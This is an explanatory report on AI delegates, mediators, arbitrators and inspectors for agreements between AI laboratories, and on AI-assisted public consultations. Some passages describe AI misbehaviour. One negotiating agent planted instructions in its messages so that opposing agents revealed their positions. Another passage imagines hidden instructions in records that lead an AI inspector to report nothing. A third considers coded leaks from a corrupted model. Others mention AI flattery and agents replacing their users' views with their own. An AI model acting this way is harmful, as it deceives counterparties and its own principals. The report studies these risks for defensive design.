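### Should people approve every move?

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) report in *Choose Your Agent* that people often reject good advice when they control each step. They put 243 people in groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. In one game, an AI adviser suggested moves that players could change or ignore. In another, an AI coach commented on moves that players had planned. In a third, players could hand a turn to an AI delegate, whose decision they could not veto. The same model powered the adviser, the coach and the delegate.

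In an earlier experiment, groups without AI captured about 54% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made no measurable difference. The delegate's advantage is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.10). Still, 44% of participants wanted the adviser if they played again, and only 19% wanted the delegate.

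Zhu and colleagues think the adviser failed because people filtered out its best suggestions and went back to cautious trades, such as swapping one chip for one chip. Players may also have had too little time to consider the advice, since they had 60 seconds for each turn and spent about 11 of them waiting for the AI.

Forethought's design avoids some of this, because people approve a finished proposal rather than every offer. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar design, in which a delegate acts unless its user vetoes the move within a set time. But the case for letting a delegate act freely is weaker outside the game, because the researchers had told the AI exactly what each chip was worth to its user. A laboratory's managers may reject a proposal because they know something about their interests that the delegate doesn't.

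In the supply-chain study, Project Deal and the chip game, the two sides dealt with each other directly, so none of the three provides evidence about a neutral mediator that holds both sides' secrets. Alder and Birch would depend on that part of Forethought's design most.

### What a delegate still can't do

An AI delegate has to know what its party wants. In Project Deal, the interviews to learn this lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. This would be harder for a laboratory's delegate, because the chief executive, the safety team and the investors may want different things.

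A delegate also has to tell its party unwelcome truths. AI models tend to flatter their users, and Forethought regards training a system to serve people's real interests, rather than their wish for immediate satisfaction, as an unsolved problem. A flattering delegate might assure Birch's managers that their opening demand was reasonable, or present a poor deal as a good one. The managers could write down their priorities at the start and have a separate system score the final proposal against them. This would catch some flattery, but not mistakes in the priorities themselves.

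Some opponents will attack the delegate. In the negotiation competition, the agent that claimed the most value planted instructions in its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. Its opponents rated their dealings with it among the worst in the competition, but they had already revealed the information. Its creator worked for a company that supplies AI negotiation to large corporations. A mediator would be a more valuable target than a delegate because a successful attack on it could expose both sides' secrets.

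*Agenda*, a proposal about deals between developers and AI systems that may not share their goals, addresses a related problem. Parties often have to reveal secrets to reach a fair deal, and either could then walk away and use what it had learned. The proposal sketches a "negotiation box", a sealed system in which each side's delegate bargains, so that neither side can exploit what the other reveals. For example, Alder's delegate could disclose a weakness in Alder's security without Birch's staff learning of it. But the box would need the kind of security that Forethought concedes doesn't exist yet.

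A more modest approach is to help human mediators. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, explore how AI agents could assist with parts of a mediator's work, and warn that parties acting in bad faith make it harder to decide whose values an agent should put first. Harvard's Belfer Center has started MOVE 37, a project to design and prototype AI tools for diplomats. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* describes a launch discussion where the organisers were still asking scholars and diplomats what problems to work on.

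### Settling disputes about the agreement

Suppose Birch runs a large experiment during the pause and calls it a safety test, while Alder calls it a violation. In Forethought's sketch of AI arbitration, the system reads the contract before any such dispute arises, and the parties confirm or correct its interpretation. The system can also point out unclear terms.

When a dispute arises, the system collects logs and messages, interviews both sides and accepts further evidence. It considers the case in light of legal precedent, common-sense morality and each party's likely view, and simulates a debate where these differ. It then issues a ruling with its reasons, and can release money that the parties deposited in advance. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for a human review, and can eventually go to court.

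Forethought thinks current language models can do basic versions of these steps. But the models can't handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, and nobody can yet show that a model is completely neutral. Courts would also have to recognise an AI arbitrator's rulings, unless the contract enforced itself. Forethought suggests giving an AI arbitrator the evidence in ordinary cases while the human arbitrator's decision remains binding. Researchers could then compare the AI with professionals, which the experiments on AI mediators and facilitators did not do.

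### Revealing one fact and hiding the rest

Alder and Birch could use structured transparency to check each other without exposing their secrets. Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about AI and nanotechnology, uses the term to cover both rivals like these and citizens checking their government. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes an arrangement in which the parties choose a few claims for outsiders to check. One such claim might be that a group of computers is only running finished models, not training new ones. The developer keeps everything else secret, including the model, its training data and customer data.

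In Forethought's sketch, Alder and Birch would jointly hire an AI inspector and agree on the questions it should answer, such as whether Birch had trained any model above a certain size during the pause. The inspector would read all of Birch's records and ask for anything that seemed missing. It would report its conclusions to both laboratories, along with how good its access had been and whether it had encountered attempts to mislead it. Birch's data would then be deleted from the inspector's servers.

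In a more ambitious version, the hardware itself would give both sides reason to believe that it was running the agreed program and could not leak or keep the data. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes related hardware for running AI models, including components that let data flow in only one direction, and concludes that developers could build it now with proven technology. But that hardware is designed to protect models and data from theft. With an inspector's hardware, a rival would also need convincing evidence that the building's owner hadn't tampered with it.

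| What could fail | What Birch, under inspection, must trust | What Alder must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It reports only the agreed facts | It is competent, and has no hidden loyalty to Birch |
| The hardware | It leaks nothing and really erases the data | Nobody has altered it or swapped it for another machine |
| The inputs | The inspector asks only for what it needs | The records are genuine and complete |

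The form of the report affects how much Birch risks. A yes or no can reveal very little, but a long written explanation could reveal secrets by accident, or through a coded message if someone had corrupted the model. Alder, however, would want an explanation before accusing anyone. The two could agree that the inspector normally answers yes or no, and that a human panel sees more only when the answer is no.

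AI companies have an additional problem, because the best available inspector may be a model that one of them made. They might use several inspectors from different developers, but models from unrelated companies often make the same mistakes.

False alarms would also add up over repeated checks. If an inspector checked Birch every month and wrongly accused it 5% of the time, an honest Birch would have a 46% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. An inspector therefore has to be very reliable before its findings lead to large penalties. Forethought considers this technology difficult for that reason and suggests starting with uses such as showing investors that a company is viable without disclosing its detailed accounts.

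### Checking what computers actually did

Most research on verifying AI agreements relies more on physical evidence of what computers did than on an AI that reads documents. The fullest overview is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. It covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A verifier has to establish that a developer's declared work follows the rules and that the developer isn't secretly doing other large-scale work.

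Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, and think that each could eventually verify compliance largely by itself:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure things such as electricity use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

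Several groups are developing the cable taps into a method called recomputation. A design in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and the related post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* works roughly as follows. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.)

1. Taps record the data that passes through the developer's network.
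2. The developer keeps the recordings and gives the verifier a signed hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can easily reconstruct the file from it, but any change to the file would change the code.
3. The verifier chooses some of the recordings at random.
4. In a room with no outside connections, computers repeat the work in those recordings and check that the results match.

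The developer's secrets stay in the room, and the developer can't alter a recording later without changing its hash. The equipment that needs the strictest security is fairly simple because it only calculates and compares hashes. Ordinary fast computers handle the demanding computation, and neither side has to trust the other's advanced chips.

Random sampling reduces the amount of checking required. If 1% of the recordings are false and the verifier checks 300 of them, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false recording. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to about 26%. A forbidden project large enough to matter would probably affect many recordings, so the method is better at detecting large violations than small ones. It can't detect work that the taps never recorded.

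*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes placing taps on the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world, so that a verifier would have fewer cables to watch. The design is schematic and would gather raw evidence for others to analyse.

### How ready is any of this?

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
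| Visits by inspectors | What is in a data centre at the time | Usable now, but they take a lot of labour |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and false records | Fairly simple to start; effectiveness unclear |
| Sensors for power and current | Whether a chip's activity fits the declared work | Laboratory measurements |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether the declared work really happened | Small pilots |
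| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
| AI inspector with secret records | Answers to agreed questions | Sketch |

Visits are the most practical option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, although the most demanding audits, which add continuous monitoring and destructive tests of hardware, are not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, but that physical access to data centres can often take their place. Readiness therefore depends partly on politics, because a government that allows more visits needs less new technology.

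Amodo Design, a hardware company, is building a recomputation pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes its results, including the failures. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither company claims to be close to finished. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists several necessary parts as off track, including the security of the recomputation servers, and reports that nobody had started trying to break recomputation. Lucid wants a complete system in a working data centre, with a paid team attacking it, within 18 months. According to *Fides*, an open-source project building software for the same approach, Amodo had counted only four of the 17 necessary strands of engineering as active.

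Sensors are at an earlier stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the electric current in an H200 chip to study whether a chip's activity matches what its owner declared. But a treaty would have to cover thousands of chips whose owner might be trying to disguise their activity.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". The estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, which makes it more credible, but the condition is demanding. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a commenter recommends starting with checks on finished models in use, because verification of training isn't ready. Until it is, auditors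 could examine models after training, but this would leave a gap in verifying a pause, because training is the activity that Alder and Birch had agreed to stop.

AI inspectors could copy some of the methods used in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks declared nuclear material, visits sites, monitors them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. AI inspectors could count chips much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, visit buildings and watch them from space. But they have no equivalent of an environmental sample. Traces of uranium can expose secret enrichment long after it has happened, whereas a forbidden training run leaves no such residue. The same chips can also train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Researchers therefore put much effort into ways of recording what chips do as they run. An article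 in Lawfare concludes that verifying AI is possible but is among the harder verification problems.

### Could a determined cheat get round it?

The simplest way for Birch to evade inspection is to do the work in a hidden data centre, since even a perfect inspection of its declared ones would reveal nothing about it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists tracking the location of AI chips among the main goals of verification, because a secret data centre still needs chips. Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as weaker support.

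Thousands of chips running for months are harder to hide than a biology laboratory, but nobody knows how well these verification methods would work against a state. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Biopreparat had a huge workforce, yet well over a decade passed before a senior scientist exposed it. Training a dangerous model will also become easier to hide if developers learn to do it with fewer chips.

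A cheat could instead corrupt the evidence. Birch might give an AI inspector false records, or hide instructions in them to find nothing wrong. Forethought admits that the technical standard is much higher when an institution is manipulating its data, perhaps with its own AI. Taps and sensors help because Birch would have to make its documents, network traffic and electricity use all fit the same false account. It would also have to commit to its recordings before it knew which ones the verifier would choose. Detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun is still an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

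Catching a cheat may change nothing unless the penalty is large enough (dF > 1 in the earlier model), and Chatham House notes that international institutions lack the power to enforce rules on AI. Alder and Birch could deposit money for an arbitrator to release, and Alder could resume its work as soon as it learned that Birch had broken the pause. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear cases, so a cheat can't escape just by keeping inspectors out. These measures would probably work better on companies than on a state that expects a new technology to give it a decisive advantage. Some proposed devices could enforce a rule directly, but Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such action, because whoever controlled the devices would have great power.

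### Commitments that come too early

Reliable commitments can prevent agreement if the parties make them too soon. Suppose Alder tells its delegate to refuse any deal worth less than 75 points, and proves that it can't change the instruction. If Birch has already done the same, the negotiation fails, because no combination of pause and inspection gives both sides 75. Both lose the deal that would have given them 73 points each.

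Unlike a person, a delegate whose code everyone can check may be unable to back down from an ultimatum, which makes the ultimatum more believable and a clash more damaging. Parties would have a motive to use such ultimatums, since Liang and Xu found that the patience written into a delegate's instructions strongly influenced its share of the gains. Alder and Birch could avoid the problem by agreeing that neither side's minimum becomes binding until both have seen what the mediator can offer.

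A rule can also become binding before anyone knows whether it is a good one. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier might prove that a developer kept a model's training below a computing limit, without anyone knowing whether that limit reduces the danger. Amodo Design wants companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some verification tools can check several rules while others work for only one. Engineers who build the narrower tools first may make a rule attractive just because it is easy to check.

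Alder and Birch could reduce this risk by having their agreement expire at the end of the pause unless both renewed it. But either could then let it end, which could be worse than keeping an imperfect rule if the danger had grown by then.

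## AI-assisted public consultations in use

An agreement between two laboratories affects many people who had no say in it. Companies, researchers and political parties have begun using AI to consult the public, most often about AI itself. These consultations have reached tens of thousands of people and produced many findings, but their organisers rarely name a decision that changed as a result.

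### Deliberating about AI agents and AI law

The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University runs Deliberative Polls. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. They then survey the same people again to estimate what the public would think if it had time to consider the subject properly.

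In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for their users. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part, and six companies collaborated on the forum: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants met in groups on Stanford's online platform, where an automated moderator manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who have been quiet. The conclusions come from surveys, so no AI has to draft a statement for the group.

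Participants liked the idea of agents doing low-risk tasks but were wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

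Neither account names a product or policy that changed. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of areas her company was already focusing on. Alice Siu of the Stanford lab announced another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope. A seminar notice on Stanford University's *Information Technology* page mentions a completed 2026 forum, but the paper it links to describes the November 2025 forum, so the notice is weak evidence that a second one took place.

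A month before the forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation that was closer to a real political decision. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. The law covers algorithms that help make decisions about people, for example in hiring, housing and healthcare. Participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that build or use these algorithms. The lab also surveyed control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

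Control groups matter because people may change their minds during a consultation for unrelated reasons, such as a scandal in the news. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 60% among participants, and from 50% to 57% among similar people who only answered the surveys. Deliberation then probably accounts for 3 of the 10 points. Small groups can also differ by chance. If opinion is about evenly split, a gap of up to 9 points could easily arise between the two national groups, and up to 18 points in Colorado. Comparing how much each person changed would be more precise, but 52 people is still a small sample.

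The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has also used control groups in its work for Meta. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) compared 1,545 people who deliberated about AI chatbots with 1,108 who did not. The lab made a similar comparison for a Meta forum on AI wearables, such as smart glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

Even a good control group of this kind can't isolate the effect of the AI, because its members had no briefing, no experts and no discussion. To do that, researchers would have to compare the automated moderator with a human one while keeping everything else the same. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects found in face-to-face Deliberative Polls. The answer matters because human moderators are scarce. Deliberation Day, an old proposal for a whole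 country to talk in small groups a few weeks before an election, would be far more realistic if software could run the discussions.

### How Polis finds support across groups

Polis is a platform for consulting many people at once without having them talk to each other. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Taiwan's government used it in 2015 to consult people about regulating Uber, and later wrote points of broad agreement into its rules.

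The software turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and draws a map with those directions as its axes. People who vote alike end up close together. To sort them into groups, the software places a few centres on the map and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the middle of its members and reassigns everyone, repeating these two steps until nobody changes group.

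Here is an invented vote with eight people and three statements about AI agents:

| Voter | The law should require licences for agents | Companies should set their own limits | Agents should ask before spending money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 2 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 3 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 4 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 5 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
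| 6 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| 7 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| 8 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

If the software looks for two groups, it puts voters 1 to 6 in one and voters 7 and 8 in the other. It can then calculate each statement's group-aware consensus by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. (The real calculation also adjusts for small numbers of votes.)

| Statement | Everyone | Voters 1–6 | Voters 7–8 | Group-aware consensus |
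|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Companies' own limits | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Ask before spending | 75% | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |

Licences have the same overall support as asking before spending, but only asking before spending has support in both groups. A simple majority vote would not show that difference.

Statements that draw more agreement score higher, so those on the most disputed questions rank lowest. A government deciding about licences would usefully learn that the issue divides people, but it would still have to make the decision. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

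An open vote is easy to manipulate. Suppose two newcomers vote like voters 7 and 8 on the first two statements but reject the third, on asking before spending. Only half of the smaller group then supports that statement, and its score drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Organisers can guard against this by choosing participants at random, but then they lose the advantage of letting anyone join.

### A public constitution for Claude

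Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having them follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works to bring public input into AI development, used Polis to let about 1,000 Americans help draft an alternative constitution (Anthropic, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

The sample matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The 1,002 participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, leaving 275 statements. For example, they rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because rewriting a constitution can't give a model that ability.

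Polis sorted participants into two groups. The researchers added statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed 85% support in each. Most statements were not very divisive. On the median one, the larger side led by 75 percentage points.

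The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, so they could not be sure that the public's model behaved as the public had asked.

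*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. Requiring support in both groups partly answers this objection, since the larger group could not impose a principle that the smaller one rejected. But this protects only minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group. A religious community that made up 3% of the sample and voted like other participants on most things would have been placed in one of the two groups, and its objection to a single principle would hardly have changed the score.

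The public constitution was an experiment, and Anthropic did not adopt it as a whole. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. This small change is one of the few in any of these consultations that anyone can trace from the public to a product. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it.

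### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, which ask people around the world about AI. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries took part in six rounds during 2025. AI helped facilitate the discussions and translate between languages, and the organisers looked for minority concerns as well as views that bridged different groups.

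Across the rounds, people worried about unfairness and misinformation. They wanted explanations of AI systems' decisions and a way to challenge them. The sixth round, with more than a thousand participants, was about AI agents and contributed to Stanford's forum. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if this makes them slower. The forum's participants had similar preferences, but the two projects worked together, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

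These numbers can depend heavily on the question. The annual review reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. The account of the sixth round gives 38% for a question about elected representatives, and a footnote adds that this finding has held steady in every round. The word "local" may explain some of the 20-point gap, or the figures may come from different rounds, but in either case politicians could cite the figure that suits them.

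The Collective Intelligence Project says that users of the findings include Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes, which used them to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It also turns public priorities into tests for AI models. For one set of tests, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to define political bias, producing 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with more than 70% agreement across the political groups. The organisation reports that its tests influenced how laboratories tuned and released models, but it doesn't name any of the models or describe what the laboratories would otherwise have done.

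### Interviews with 81,000 people

The largest of these projects is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. It ended up with interviews from 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages.

Claude drafted an interview plan, which researchers revised. It then asked a fixed set of questions and its own follow-ups based on the answers. Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, which people checked before publication.

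The most common main hope, held by 19% of people, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. When the interviewer asked what they hoped to gain from this, many said they wanted more time with their families, which an ordinary questionnaire could easily have missed. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human control over decisions (22%). Overall, 67% were positive about AI.

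The last figure comes from people who already use Claude and had agreed to talk about it, and the interviewer asked for their hopes before their fears. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Participants also did not hear one another's reasons, so this was a very large set of private conversations rather than a deliberation.

Anthropic writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, reinforced the importance of work it was already doing, and led to a further study of how Claude affects people's wellbeing. It also shares the results with policymakers and researchers. In this account, the company does not identify any decision that the interviews reversed.

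When one company's model asks the questions, classifies the answers and chooses the quotations, it could also steer the results. If Claude tended to follow up on complaints about jobs but not on complaints about Anthropic, the published categories would underrepresent complaints about Anthropic. Researchers could check for this by having people, or another company's model, interview a random sample of the participants and classify their answers.

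### A political party and a climate assembly

The Japanese political party Team Mirai, founded in 2025 by the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno, uses AI to consult the public. It won a seat in the upper house in July 2025 and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes the consultation process. Someone tells a chatbot about a problem, the chatbot asks questions and drafts a proposal, and the person confirms that the draft matches their experience. If enough other people support the proposal, it becomes official and the party's lawmakers may submit it.

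Many of the resulting bills are small and uncontroversial, such as offering men the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, or improving school support for children with learning disabilities. On divisive issues, the party takes no position, holds a direct vote, and acts only if there is consensus. This is a sensible way for a new party to use the technology, but it leaves others to settle the hardest political questions.

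In Seoul, a team led by the political scientist Euiyoung Kim ran an assembly of 50 residents, chosen at random from one district, to deliberate on climate policy. Other residents could submit opinions online. AI helped them express their views clearly, showed which views many people shared, found answers in the news and summarised the comments for the assembly. This design addresses a common complaint about citizens' assemblies, that they exclude almost everybody, while leaving the deliberation to the 50 members.

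### When AI representatives deliberate

Habermolt goes much further, because its users don't have to be present. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI delegates argue on behalf of the people they represent. By the time of their report it had hosted 140 deliberations and 159 agents. A deliberation works like this:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views.
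2. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through open deliberations and joins those it thinks it knows enough about.
3. It writes an opinion for its user and may propose a statement for the whole group.
4. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the voting rule from the Habermas Machine picks a winner.
5. The user can read and change anything the agent wrote, and the site recalculates the result.

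Agents that worked from their notes alone wrote rather similar opinions. On a software measure of text similarity, where 1 is the maximum, opinions in the same deliberation averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions in a deliberation began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more varied opinions.

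Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own views were replacing the users'. The comparison is not conclusive, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people with unusual views may have been more willing to do one. But agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). This fits earlier evidence that different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. A vote among 54 agents may therefore reflect far fewer than 54 independent opinions.

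The winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others and had two AI judges rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely a policymaker could follow each result. Habermolt's statements scored 2.2 and 1.5, while those from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. But the judges disagreed about whether users' agents would accept the specific statements, which beat an ordinary summary 26% of the time by one judge's count and 87% by the other's. This disagreement makes the ratings weak evidence about what real users would endorse.

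The most important safeguard is the user's power to correct the agent, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Users have more to check when their agents do more. A weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to misrepresent them, but correcting an agent's notes did not change its contributions to earlier deliberations.

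Low and colleagues recognise that such a system could distort collective decisions while appearing to involve many people. An official who saw 54 opinions about a risky technology could not tell how many of the 54 people had read what their agents wrote. Habermolt has nevertheless attracted interest. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, became one of its most active users, and the petition site Change.org hired its team.

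### What these deployments cannot show

Of these projects, only Stanford's deliberations report a comparison group that did not use the AI. The test of the public constitution compared two models, not two ways of consulting people. Team Mirai might have proposed the same vaccine bill after reading ordinary letters. Its voters may have liked its founder or wanted a new party, so its eleven seats do not measure the chatbot's effect. The Seoul assembly might have reached the same recommendations with summaries by human staff, or with no outside comments.

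Without a comparison, nobody can detect steering either. The citizens' assembly that used the Habermas Machine also lacked one. In the charity experiment, researchers could detect a possible shift in where the money went because the same groups also held discussions without a facilitator.

Another problem is that people who volunteer to join Habermolt or talk to Claude about AI probably like AI more than their neighbours do. Even a sample of 80,000 such volunteers would have this bias.

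A district that already planned to hold several assemblies could test AI support fairly at little extra cost. It could randomly assign some assemblies to AI support and others to human staff, then compare what members learned, how their views changed and what they recommended. One pair of assemblies would not be enough, because any two groups of 50 people differ by chance. Before each assembly met, organisers could also record what the council intended to do, which would help show whether the recommendations changed anything.

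### Would people accept it, and whom would they trust?

People seem less willing to join a deliberation if AI runs it. In 2025 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch had 1,850 people in Germany read about online deliberations in which either AI or humans did tasks such as moderating. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. Responses varied with people's attitudes to AI, so a consultation run by AI might mainly attract people who already approve of it. However, the participants had only read a description, and people who have used AI facilitators often like them, as in the charity experiment.

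Surveys of trust point in an awkward direction for the companies sponsoring these projects. In a representative survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
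| AI companies | 15% |

The result is more credible because it comes from an AI company, which had no reason to exaggerate it. But the question was about making decisions, and someone might let a company host a discussion without letting it decide anything.

People often trust AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. In the sixth Global Dialogues round, respondents trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, and trusted social media platforms, elected representatives and civil servants least. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that 31.9% of people in Asia trusted AI companies and fewer trusted their government, while people in Europe trusted government more than AI companies. Organizers of an international consultation about a risky technology would therefore struggle to find one host that everyone trusted. Several hosts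 could each run the same process in their own region and publish the results together.

These surveys suggest that universities or other independent bodies should run consultations, perhaps with AI doing the routine work. But people's trust in a chatbot is not a good reason to rely on it, since they may trust it for its patient and agreeable replies even if its summaries are inaccurate.

### The builders' own verdict

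At a workshop in Seoul on 5 July 2026, people who build and study these tools generally agreed that AI works best in narrow roles, such as helping citizens turn their views into policy proposals or making a debate clearer. Many thought it could do more for citizens' assemblies by helping members reflect and listen than by simulating a larger crowd. Some also warned that an AI interviewer has power because it selects what to ask, what information it retains and how to report what people said.

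At the end, the participants held a Polis vote among themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the most widely supported statement was that most of today's AI tools for cooperation would fail when real political incentives came into play. Voters most strongly rejected the prediction that by 2036 people would be better off handing their decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want.

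The first result is striking because many of the voters had worked on such tools for years and had good reason to be hopeful. But only 57 people voted, casting 1,165 votes on 33 statements, an average of about 20 each. They were not a random sample of people in the field, and the statement isn't specific about which tools would fail or how. Their vote is an informed guess that nobody has properly tested.

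The cases so far are consistent with the guess but don't prove it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, participants thought that AI becomes less useful when people want opposing things, and Team Mirai avoids acting on those issues. Most of the consultations about AI had no power over anyone, so companies and campaigners had little reason to manipulate them. That could change quickly if a vote on Polis decided whether a company could release a profitable model. Rivals could recruit voters, lobbyists could write statements, and a losing side could attack the software that sorted participants into groups.

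Taiwan's public consultation on Uber influenced the rules even though the company and taxi drivers had opposing financial interests. This suggests that consultations can succeed in such disputes, but the government remained free to set the rules itself.

### Should the results ever bind anyone?

In 2025 Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud argued that AI can help a public discover what its members think and where they might agree, but that it would be dangerous to make the results binding. Their main reason is that people don't have fixed preferences for a machine to collect. What people say they want depends on how and why someone asks them. The figures of 58% and 38% for nearly the same question are an example. Revel and Pénigaud also warn that leaders could use these tools to justify decisions they have already made.

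Another argument concerns accountability. Voters can remove a government that makes a bad decision about a dangerous technology, but they can't remove 503 people chosen at random or the software that summarised their views. A binding result would also give whoever controls the software a reason to tamper with it. Other critics fear gradual disempowerment, in which institutions come to rely on AI and stop needing people.

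The opposite worry is that companies can easily ignore a non-binding consultation. A company can thank participants for a thoughtful discussion and carry on as before, and after a few such experiences people may stop taking part. Election results bind everyone, even though they also depend on how questions are worded and on the public mood at the time.

A government can also take a middle position by promising to respond to recommendations without promising to follow them. Ireland did something like this without AI. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and voters changed the constitution in a referendum the following year. The assembly put the question on the agenda, but elected politicians and then voters made the decision. An AI-assisted assembly on a risky technology could work the same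 way, with a deadline for a written reply to each recommendation.

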